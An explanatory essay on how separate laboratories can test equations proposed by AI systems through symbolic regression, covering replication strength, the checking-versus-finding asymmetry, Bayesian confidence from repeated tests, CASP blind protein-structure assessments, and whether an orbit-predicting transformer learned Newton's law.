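# Independent replication of AI-proposed scientific laws by separate laboratories

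## What it means for another laboratory to test a machine-found equation

Scientists increasingly use computer programs to search experimental data for equations. When a program produces an explicit formula, such as one relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, other scientists can check it against their own measurements. They do not need access to the program or trust in it or the people who run it. This is a main argument for having AI systems give their findings as equations. The argument depends on independent replication, in which a separate laboratory makes new measurements that can support or contradict the original claim.

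Here, a machine-found equation is a formula relating measurable quantities that a program selected from many candidates because it fitted a set of data. It becomes a candidate law when someone claims that it holds beyond those data.

### From a table of measurements to a formula

Machines usually find equations by symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the shape of the formula beforehand, such as a straight line, and the computer works out only the constants. In symbolic regression, the program also searches for the shape. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes how such programs combine variables with operators, such as addition, division and exponentials, into candidate equations and look for the ones that fit the data best, often with a penalty for complexity.

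Suppose the table has one row per planet, with its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and its orbital period in years. Jupiter's distance is 5.2 and its period is 11.86 years. The candidate "period equals distance" gives 5.2 years, which is too short, and "period equals distance squared" gives 27, which is too long. The square root of the distance cubed gives 11.86, and it works for the other planets too. This is Kepler's third law, published in 1619. A real search scores a very large number of candidates against every row. Nasim, Jiang and Xue note in *Expediting Symbolic Regression for Science Using Scientific Approaches* that the number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

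Programs have been rediscovering laws of this kind for decades. *BACON* (Langley, 1977) introduced the first of a series of programs that searched for products and ratios that stay constant. For Kepler's third law, distance D and period P rise together, so the program computed D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplied it by D to get D²/P, which rises. It then multiplied D²/P by D/P to get D³/P², which was the same in every row of data. For the ideal gas law, Nasim and colleagues explain that BACON worked from controlled experiments. Pressure times volume is constant when the amount of gas and the temperature are fixed, and adding those two quantities one at a time gives PV/nT ≈ 8.32.

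In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer is sceptical of these successes. The Kepler data for the first BACON program described three imaginary planets, at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27, which the program's makers had invented to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that a quadratic, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10, passes through the same three points, as do infinitely many other curves. Measuring a fourth planet would distinguish the two formulas, but how easily depends on its distance. At distance 6, Kepler's law gives a period of 14.7 and the quadratic gives 14.5, a difference that a rough measurement would miss, while at distance 25 they give 125 and 149.

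### What outsiders need before they can test it

The formula alone is not enough for a test. Whoever publishes it has to supply:

- The variables, and how to measure each one. "Distance" in Kepler's law means the semi-major axis, half the longest width of the orbit. A tester who used the planet's distance on the night of observation could reject a correct law.
- The units. In years and Earth distances the constant in Kepler's law is 1. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, recovered the same relation for the same planets as p = √(0.1319d³), because they had scaled the variables differently.
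- The constants, with the values that the original team used in the fit.
- Any input tables. The machine-found formula for the stability of perovskites, a large family of crystals, takes ionic radii from a published table, and a different table can give a different answer.
- The domain of validity, meaning the range of conditions over which the authors claim that the equation holds.
- The expected error. Without it nobody can say whether a miss of one per cent counts against the formula. A later BACON program accepted 0.971 as its constant for all the planets although the Earth's own row gave 0.986, because its users had set the noise margin wide enough.

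A standard equation for the properties of water, maintained by the International Association for the Properties of Water and Steam, shows how much detail a tester can need in practice. No AI system discovered it, but its release document, IAPWS (2018), provides nearly everything a tester would want. It gives the coefficients for an expression with 56 terms in its main part. It specifies a value for the gas constant that is out of date by about one part in 60,000, and instructs users to keep it because the coefficients were fitted with that value. The stated domain runs up to 1273 kelvin and 1000 megapascals, with a warning about unphysical behaviour close to the critical point. The document also includes tables of test values, so that users can check their own code for mistakes before concluding that the equation is wrong. However, IAPWS describes its error tolerances as expert judgement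 with no statistical significance, so it is unclear how much a measurement slightly outside them should count against the equation.

Chemical regulators have a similar list. OECD (2004) set out principles for formulas that predict a chemical's properties or effects from its structure. Such a formula should have a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a domain where it applies, and measures of how well it fits the original data and predicts outside data. Vendors sometimes keep a commercial model's algorithm private, and OECD notes that nobody can then establish the model's performance independently. OECD (2023) keeps these requirements for models and adds checks on individual predictions, because a sound formula can still give a bad answer for a substance outside its domain.

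The 2004 principles also call for a mechanistic interpretation, but only "if possible". That qualification seems right for machine-found equations too. Langley and Zytkow contrast the ideal gas law, which describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related, with the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the relationship through colliding particles. A laboratory can test the description thoroughly without knowing the explanation, and a successful test would not show that any particular explanation is correct.

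### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

People use the word "tested" for several quite different activities. The table puts them in rough order of strength.

| Check | What happens | What it can reveal | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The original team scores the formula on rows that it kept back from the search | Overfitting, where a formula follows the random scatter in the rows used to find it | Anything that affects the whole dataset |
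| Re-analysis | Other people examine the original data again | Coding mistakes, misprints, unjustified exclusions | The measurements themselves |
| Repeating the same experiment | Another group follows the original procedure | Chance results, a bad batch, an operator's slip | Faults built into the procedure |
| New data under the same conditions | Another group measures new cases in its own way, inside the original range | Biased instruments, unrepresentative samples | A wrong formula that agrees with the right one inside that range |
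| New conditions | Another group measures outside the original range | Missing variables, wrong exponents | Behaviour further out |

Only the last three count as replication, because only they use fresh data. Fresh data are measurements from outside the original dataset that other people make or gather after the original team has settled on the equation. For Kepler's law, timing the same planets again would repeat the experiment. Ceres, a dwarf planet between Mars and Jupiter, would provide new data under the same conditions, and pairs of stars orbiting each other would provide new conditions.

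Testing a formula on held-out data takes the least effort of any check, but it is also the easiest check to spoil. If a team tries many formulas and publishes the one with the best held-out score, it has in effect used the held-out data in its search. A small dataset may leave nothing to hold out. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that recovered Kepler's law from 13 bodies orbiting the Sun, all of which were in the training data. Success was measured by whether the formulas matched the known law, which is a reasonable way to check a method but can't be used to check a new law.

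The work of Cornelio, Dash and colleagues shows how testing an equation under new conditions can reveal its limits, although they used only published data. Their formula for the solar system came within 0.64 per cent of every planet's period, but it omitted mass. In the full law, the period depends on the combined mass of the two bodies. The Sun makes up nearly all of that total in the solar system, so the omission barely affects the result there. Around a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass, a planet takes about 3.2 times as long to orbit as it would at the same distance from the Sun, and the formula fails badly. Further timing of the Sun's planets, at ordinary precision, would not have exposed the problem. When the team added planets of other stars to the data, the best formula included the star's mass. Data on binary stars, where both masses matter, produced √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), which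 is very nearly the full law.

In the binary-star result, two other formulas fitted the same data better than the nearly correct one, with worst errors of 0.15 and 0.31 per cent against 0.53 per cent, but both depend on the masses and the distance in the wrong way. The team identified the nearly correct formula by comparing the candidates with Newtonian mechanics, which it had given to a reasoning program as a set of axioms. That comparison is impossible for a relation that no existing theory covers, so researchers have to choose between the candidates by taking measurements under conditions where their predictions differ.

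An equation that passes a test under new conditions may still fail a later one. The Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, was based on known distances and also fit Uranus and Ceres when astronomers discovered them. For Neptune, it gives 38.8 times Earth's distance from the Sun, but the true figure is about 30. A failure under new conditions is also harder to interpret than a failure in one of the weaker checks. It may mean that the formula is wrong, or only that it holds over a narrower domain than claimed. A tester who has changed the samples, the instruments and the temperature all at once may not be able to tell which change caused the failure.

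### What makes a laboratory independent

A replication is informative to the extent that the second group would not make the first group's mistakes. Using a separate laboratory does not guarantee this, because independence consists of several properties, and a laboratory can have some without the others.

Researchers in another laboratory bring different habits and may be less hopeful of a particular result. Using different samples guards against an impurity in one batch. Writing the analysis code separately guards against a shared bug, and separate funding guards against a shared interest in the outcome. Different instruments help only if they are also calibrated separately. Suppose two laboratories test the gas law with pressure gauges that both read 2 per cent high because one supplier calibrated them against a faulty standard. Both will find a gas constant of about 8.48 instead of the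 correct 8.31, and both will take the agreement as confirmation.

A replication is less independent if the second laboratory uses the AI system that proposed the equation to choose the test conditions, clean the data or judge the fit, because a flaw in that system can then produce the same error in both laboratories. This can happen unintentionally when both groups subscribe to the same model.

The history of optics includes a case of two sources sharing an error. In the second century Ptolemy compiled tables of how light bends on passing from air into water, and in the thirteenth century Witelo published tables that repeat Ptolemy's with a change in a single line. Heeffer shows that their agreement is weak evidence, because either Ptolemy or a later translator had adjusted the numbers to follow a rule. The angles of refraction go up in steps of 7.5, 7, 6.5 degrees and so on, each exactly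 half a degree smaller than the last, a pattern unlikely in raw measurements. A symbolic regression program run on Ptolemy's figures could find a quadratic formula that fits them exactly, and Witelo's figures would appear to replicate it. But the correct law involves sines, and for light arriving at 80 degrees Ptolemy's table is wrong by about two degrees.

In 1604, Kepler realized that Witelo's numbers could not be trusted by noticing how regular the differences between them were. This re-analysis, one of the weaker checks in the table, revealed something that a comparison of two supposedly separate sources had hidden. The table's ordering should therefore not be taken too strictly, because a re-analysis by someone who suspects a problem can be worth more than new data from a laboratory that is independent in name only.

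New measurements can also be wrong along with the prediction they are meant to test. General relativity predicts that light is stretched as it leaves a massive body, an effect called gravitational redshift. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed to have confirmed it. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning, because both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. Later experiments did confirm that the redshift occurs.

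The value of the argument for explicit equations depends on how much easier it is to check a formula than to find one. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues think that checking has already become the bottleneck, since programs now produce hypotheses faster than experts can examine them. The argument's value also depends on whether outsiders can run the experiment. They may be unable to if the result came from a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, and nobody else has the equipment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as an advantage of science that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter. But people who cannot do the experiment themselves have to rely on the proposing laboratory's account of it.

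## Is checking a law easier than finding one?

People who want AI systems to report equations usually assume that checking a formula takes less effort or skill than producing it. This claim, called the generator-verifier asymmetry, is true of some problems. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial division requires trying 23 primes, from 2 to 83, while checking the answer requires only multiplying 83 by 97. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the check still takes a fraction of a second but the search becomes practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

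*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes from such cases that an unreliable AI generator is acceptable if its mistakes are much easier to catch than correct answers are to produce. The essay also gives an example closer to science. Someone who guesses the solution to a differential equation can check it by substituting it into the equation, so it doesn't matter how they arrived at it. If laws of nature could be checked this easily, a program that proposed a hundred bad laws for every good one would still be useful, and nobody would need to know how it worked.

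### The case for the asymmetry

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, where "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly. For those problems, finding a solution would be harder, in a strict mathematical sense, than checking one.

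In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can see whether it works. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it.

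This kind of preparation may be the best reason to expect that checking an equation is easier than finding one. Once a laboratory has measured a quantity under new conditions, it can compare the result with every formula proposed for that quantity, with almost no extra work. The comparison is a valid test only for formulas that their proposers fixed before seeing the result.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a more specific argument for explicit hypotheses in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Most current AI systems, including large language models, learn to predict without formulating explicit hypotheses.

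The argument for separating the two parts is that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, and Bengio and colleagues infer that a relatively small number of well-chosen experiments could, in principle, identify them.

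In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the system weighs many theories and never commits to one. It gives each theory a weight proportional to how probable the theory makes the observed data, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories. The prior falls exponentially with length, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The system then proposes experiments likely to shift the weights, and people run or simulate them. Bengio and colleagues expect the leading theories to be readable, because concise causal mechanisms written in mathematics or ordinary language would score well.

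This is a research plan, and it says that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. It calls scientific knowledge provisional because a search can miss a better theory. Its argument covers the number of experiments but not the cost of each one. What outside laboratories can test also depends on which part of the system they see. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, describes the predictor as a "queryable" network of theories. In LawZero's announcement of a safety case for the system, the predictor's task is to estimate the probability of events. A laboratory given only a probability for one event would have much less to test than one given the equation behind it.

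### Objections

The comparison with NP gives limited support to the idea that checking a law is easier than finding one, because NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. For some other problems, checking is harder than finding. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A customer can avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs that obviously stop, and a laboratory can likewise refuse to test a formula whose variables it cannot measure. This makes checking easier, but it may also exclude correct laws.

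The factors of a number are a short proof that the factorisation is correct. A correct law has no such proof, because it is a claim about every case in its domain. A law about planets, for example, can't be proved by listing planets that obey it, although one planet that breaks it is enough to refute it. The analogy with factoring therefore supports the view that refuting a law can be easy much more than the view that confirming one is.

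In their 2025 review of verification, Cornelio and colleagues describe one kind of short proof for equations. A system called AI-Hilbert takes background axioms and data, looks for a polynomial formula that follows from both, and produces a set of multipliers along with the formula. For example, suppose the axioms are x − y = 0 and y − z² = 0, and the proposed law is x − z² = 0. Adding the two axioms gives the law, so the multipliers are 1 and 1. Anyone can do that sum, however long the search took. But the sum shows only that the law follows from the axioms, and if an axiom is false, the law may be false too. Cornelio and colleagues also point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, since quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

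Wei says that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, many checks at once, little noise, and a way to rank solutions. People can usually agree on what makes a good formula for a measurable quantity and rank the candidates, because they can compare the size of the errors. They can run many fast checks with little noise only if somebody has already collected good data.

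The standard examples of answers that are easier to check than to find come from fields where a computer can do the whole check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding, mathematics and web search. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. He notes that such a system can "overfit" to a single problem without harm, because people want only the solution to that problem. But a law is useful only if it holds beyond the cases that produced it, so a tester has to rule out overfitting.

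The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking is generally easier than finding. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who by Wentworth's account thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy and that people can therefore delegate a great deal of work to AI. Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. The same objection applies to Wei's website example, because a visitor can see that a page loads but cannot see a security hole.

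Wentworth does not offer a survey of household goods, and extending his argument from shopping to science is a large step. A comment beneath his essay does this with the example of a biology paper about a protein's role in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but one paper does not contain enough information to show whether its result is correct.

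Having an equation resolves part of this objection, because the tester knows exactly which number to check, though not which conditions to change. The machine-found formula for the solar system omitted the star's mass, so a tester without a theory of gravity would have had no particular reason to look for planets around a lighter star. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for variables missing from a formula than for the formula's explicit predictions.

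Cornelio and colleagues, by contrast, worry about the backlog of unchecked hypotheses. Part of the problem is that people use "discovery" loosely. The review notes that in drug and materials research, it often means naming a promising candidate before anyone has tested it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "finding" a law, which can mean discovering a correct one or only proposing a candidate. Discovering a correct law includes ruling out incorrect ones, so almost by definition it takes at least as much work as the checking it involves. But a program can propose a candidate in a millisecond, which takes less time and effort than nearly any experiment, and better programs will widen the gap. Cornelio and colleagues want to automate more of the checking, but most of the methods they discuss check formulas against theory, which does not speed up the experiments.

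### Three separate costs

In a comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a reader recommends separating tasks that take a lot of resources to check from those that are hard to check for other reasons. For an equation, it helps to consider separately the resources needed to compute the prediction, make the measurement, and judge whether a mismatch refutes the equation.

Computing the prediction is usually trivial. To predict Jupiter's orbital period with Kepler's third law, one cubes 5.2 and takes the square root. But a short equation can be very hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can use the equations of quantum physics directly to predict the properties of large molecules, so chemists work with approximations. If a laboratory's measurement disagreed with such a prediction, the laboratory would have to consider whether the approximation was at fault. Equations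 found by symbolic regression are rarely this hard to apply, since most give a number as soon as someone fills in the variables.

Often all the work of checking a law is in the measurement, and the amount of work varies enormously. A school laboratory can time a pendulum in a minute. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one in 2015, using two detectors with arms four kilometres long. The difficulty also differs between fields. Physicists can often run controlled experiments with repeatable, quantitative results, while biologists, according to Cornelio and colleagues, typically depend on manual work such as altering genes or observing behaviour. Clinical researchers face ethical limits and large differences between patients. An explicit formula does not reduce these difficulties, but it can help a laboratory choose the most informative measurement.

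It takes expertise to decide whether a 1 per cent mismatch between a formula and a measurement comes from the formula, the instrument or the sample, and it may take further experiments. People tend to skip these checks when the formula and the measurement agree, even though a faulty instrument can also produce agreement.

### How many wrong formulas survive

An example with invented numbers shows how fresh measurements help rule out wrong formulas. Suppose a program considers the correct formula and a million wrong ones. Each wrong formula has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the original data, so about 100 fit. A laboratory then makes one fresh measurement, which each wrong formula has a 5 per cent chance of passing. That leaves 5 wrong formulas on average. A second, independent test with the same pass rate leaves an average of 0.25, so the chance that any wrong formula remains is about 22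 per cent.

Each test divides the number of survivors by 20. If the program had considered 20 million wrong formulas instead of a million, one more test would have offset the increase. The number of tests needed therefore grows very slowly with the number of candidates, which is the strongest mathematical argument that checking a law is easier than finding one. It also explains why Bengio and colleagues expect a few good experiments to be enough. A million candidates correspond to about 20 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The original data provide about 13 bits and each new test a little over 4. None of this depends on the formula being readable, so an opaque predictor, which gives predictions without a formula, could be tested in the same way.

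This calculation depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which a laboratory can't take for granted. All 100 survivors fit the original data, so under similar conditions they will make similar predictions. If 90 per cent of them passed each new test, two tests would leave 81, and it would take 57 tests to get down to 0.25. The laboratory has to measure where the predictions differ. King similarly recommends that when several mechanisms predict the same observations, an AI system should design interventions that tell them apart.

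Now suppose the laboratory has found such conditions. The true value is 60, and the 100 wrong formulas give predictions spread evenly between 0 and 100. A formula passes if its prediction is within 2.5 of the laboratory's reading. If the laboratory accurately reads 60, 5 wrong formulas still pass. The table shows what a second laboratory can add.

| First reading | Second laboratory | Wrong formulas left after both tests | Correct formula |
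|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Measures accurately under new conditions where the predictions differ again | 0.25 on average | Passes both |
| 60 | Repeats the same conditions with separately calibrated instruments and reads 61 | 4 | Passes both |
| 64 | Repeats the same conditions with the same calibration fault and also reads 64 | 5 | Fails both |

In the bottom row, both instruments read 4 units too high. Any formula that matched the first faulty reading also matches the second, so the second test eliminates no formulas, or almost none when the readings include random scatter. The shared fault has also eliminated the correct formula, so the two laboratories agree completely on a set of formulas that are all wrong.

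In the middle row, the second laboratory does careful work with independent instruments, which guards against measurement error, but it still removes only one wrong formula out of five. Its result shows that the first reading was about right. But a formula that matched that reading by coincidence will match again at the same point, so ruling it out requires testing under new conditions.

However, new conditions do not always expose a shared fault. In the earlier gas-law example, two laboratories whose pressure gauges share a calibration error would keep accepting the wrong gas constant at every pressure they tried.

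### What one successful replication is worth

Bayes' rule turns these pass rates into a degree of confidence. After a formula passes a test, the odds that it is correct equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance that a correct formula passes and divided by the chance that a wrong one passes. If a correct formula passes 95 per cent of the time and a wrong one 5 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds by 19.

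Suppose 101 equally plausible formulas fit the original data, and someone publishes one of them. The odds that it is the correct one start at 1 to 100. One successful replication multiplies the odds by 19, which raises them to 19 to 100, a probability of 16 per cent. A second success, from an independent test under new conditions, raises them to 361 to 100, or 78 per cent. If the second laboratory is certain to repeat the first one's errors, its success multiplies the odds by about 1, and the probability stays at 16 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance of a shared fault, the second success multiplies the odds by about 4, and the probability reaches only 43 per cent.

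The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If existing theory already gave the formula a 30 per cent chance of being correct, one successful replication would raise that to 89 per cent. Two scientists who start with different odds can therefore accept the same result, calculate correctly and still disagree about the law. The calculation also assumes that the correct formula was among the candidates. If there is only an even chance that it was, the odds start at 1 to 200, and two independent successes raise the formula's chance of being correct to 64 per cent instead of 78.

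### Why tests do not settle the matter

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of successful tests can prove a universal law. A law covers an unlimited number of cases, and a laboratory can test only some of them, so the next case may always be an exception. But a single genuine exception contradicts the law. Popper concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories, and that a theory that survives severe tests earns some standing but does not become more probable.

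Popper would therefore have objected to the percentages above. A Bayesian can answer that they measure confidence in one formula relative to a list of rivals, which is often what a scientist needs to know. But the Bayesian then concedes part of Popper's point. Infinitely many formulas pass through any finite set of measurements, and the calculation gave a definite result only because it was limited to 101 of them.

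Many laboratories can confirm a wrong formula if its error is too small for them to detect. School textbooks give the period of a pendulum as 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. The formula leaves out the width of the swing. For a swing of 5 degrees to each side, the true period is only 0.05 per cent longer. At 20 degrees the difference is 0.8 per cent, and at 90 degrees it is 18 per cent. Laboratories that time small swings to within 1 per cent will confirm the formula, however many of them try. If each timing scatters by 1 per cent, a laboratory would have to average well over a thousand timings to detect the error at 5 degrees, and a clock that ran 0.05 per cent slow would still hide it.

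Whether this counts as a failure of testing depends on what the authors claimed, since the formula is excellent for small swings but false as a general law of pendulums. Bengio and colleagues expect their proposed system to favour such approximate theories where exact ones are impractical, and they note that these theories may be valid only within a particular domain. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that passing a test does not settle how strong a claim researchers may make. Li wants them to state, with every result, both the claim that the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it does not. For the pendulum, the stronger claim would be that the formula holds for swings of any width.

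Failed tests are also less decisive than Popper's contrast suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the sample and everything else that might affect the result. If the result does not match the prediction, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but which one cannot be determined by logic alone.

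Astronomers met both possibilities in the nineteenth century. Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and questioned the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. Mercury also departed from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time near the Sun, but nobody found it. In 1915, Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, and he could not have known from the mismatches alone that Newton's law was at fault only in Mercury's case.

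Duhem's point also affects the Bayesian calculation. Suppose a formula has a 78 per cent probability of being correct after two successes and then fails a third test. If the test conditions were certainly sound, the failure would divide the odds by 19 and lower the probability to 16 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some background assumption is wrong, in which case any formula would fail. A correct formula then fails 24 per cent of the time and a wrong one 96 per cent, so the failure divides the odds by only 4 and the probability falls to 47 per cent. To learn more, the laboratory has to check its gauges, samples and procedures, which may take longer than the original test.

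### When checking is cheaper than finding

Checking a law is most clearly easier than finding one when measurements are inexpensive. A laboratory that already has the equipment and samples can make a few new measurements in conditions where the candidate laws predict different results, and each measurement rules out most of the wrong formulas. When every hypothesis needs its own experiment, as with new drugs or materials, a program that generates hypotheses faster mainly adds to the number waiting to be tested.

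The formula also has to stay fixed. Suppose its authors can try 20 adjustments after seeing the new measurement, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a match. A wrong formula then passes 64 per cent of the time, and a success multiplies the odds that the formula is right by less than 2 instead of 19. An explicit equation helps because anyone can compare the version tested with the version published. The authors also have to state the formula's domain in advance, because if they can narrow it after each failure, no measurement will count against the formula.

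Independent errors are the hardest condition to meet because they cost money to ensure. The cheapest way to test another group's equation is to borrow its samples, follow its procedure and run its analysis code. This can be quick, but the second laboratory then inherits most of the first group's possible mistakes. Making new samples and calibrating the instruments separately costs more, and any comparison of the effort of finding a law with the effort of checking it should include that expense.

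## What an equation adds to predictions that can already be tested

New measurements can rule out an opaque predictor just as they can rule out a formula, which is a serious objection to the case for equations. If a company stops altering a neural network and lets outsiders run it, they can compare its output with their own measurements without needing an equation or taking the company's word for anything.

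### Blind tests of protein predictions

Biologists have run tests of this kind since 1994. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, research groups compete every two years to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, laboratories that have determined a structure by experiment tell the organisers before releasing it. The organisers publish only the sequence, the competitors send in predicted shapes, and independent assessors score these blind against the experimental structure. CASP (2026) does not let assessors compete in the part of the contest they judge, and posts the predictions and scores on its website.

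The competitors cannot fit their programs to the answers, because the answers are unpublished. They also don't have to hand over their programs, so the assessors can test a network without running it themselves.

According to CASP's latest call for proteins, programs first computed the overall folds of most proteins correctly in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, often matched the accuracy of experiments on single proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* describes single-protein prediction as largely solved since then. The same overview reports that 110 research groups made over 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round, for 101 targets supplied by 56 experimental groups. Progress had slowed by then. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly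 more than half of the protein complexes (assemblies of several molecules) to high accuracy.

The latest round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome in late 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, credits a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with several first places. These include the categories for single proteins and for immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. CASP had singled out immune complexes as a major failure area for deep learning. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself and gives rankings without accuracies, so it does not show whether anyone has got past the plateau of 2024.

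Opaque predictors can also meet some of the other requirements for a testable equation. CASP has found that groups' error estimates for their own protein models are consistently reliable. Predictions can be public long before anyone tests them. King notes that the AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A laboratory that determines one of those structures next year can look up the prediction without running the network.

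The objection therefore seems right. Scientists came to rely on AlphaFold 2 without an equation, because neutral judges had compared its predictions with unpublished data.

CASP is unusual, though, because it depends on dozens of laboratories sharing unpublished results and on the predictors' developers agreeing to enter.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A blind test also covers only the kind of question included in it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicted planetary orbits very well had learned the law of gravity behind them.

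A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict the next position in a sequence by training on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. On systems not used in training, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The team then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force. The fine-tuning used 9,000 simulated pairs of a star and a planet, plus two data points from each of 1,000 test pairs. To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers ran PySR, a symbolic regression program, on its predicted forces for five samples of 1,000 points, with the two masses and the distance as inputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², but PySR returned a different formula each time.

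| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Fault visible on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Does not fade to zero at great distances |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | Omits distance and one mass |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Omits distance and one mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Keeps changing sign as distance grows |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Omits distance and one mass |

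The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 always give a value between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and that difference in distance alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000.

The equation search does not seem to be at fault. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

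Researchers still dispute what the network had learned. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained networks on continuous coordinates instead. A network given only the two latest positions encoded the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. One given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse instead, and the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. But the second network predicted orbits more accurately, so a comparison based on orbit prediction would have favoured the network that was further from Newton's law.

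Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning, which they argue overwrote physics that the network already contained. They report a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square pattern when they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal activity. Methods that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

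All three groups used simulated planets and a law they already knew, and they still disagree about whether this kind of network contains it. Nobody could disagree in this way about what cos(cos(2.19m₁)) predicts. But a formula extracted this way summarizes only some of a network's outputs, so if another laboratory confirmed it, that would support the formula but provide little evidence about the network's other predictions.

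### Four things an equation adds

People would notice if someone changed a published equation. If the exponent in Kepler's third law went from 1.5 to 1.51, Jupiter's predicted period would rise from 11.9 years to 12.1, and anyone with the original paper could trace the difference to the exponent. A company can retrain an online model overnight, and its users may see only slightly different numbers. An equation has less of an advantage over a network that people can download, because the network's makers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

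Other laboratories can also use an equation without the proposer's computers or permission. Anyone can test Kepler's law with a pocket calculator, for example. By contrast, Google DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights (the numbers the network learned in training) confidential. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that scientists can now download them for certain non-commercial uses, at the company's "sole discretion". Vafa and colleagues also lacked the access they needed to fine-tune three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they ran a much smaller test, with 10 known forces for each of five solar systems.

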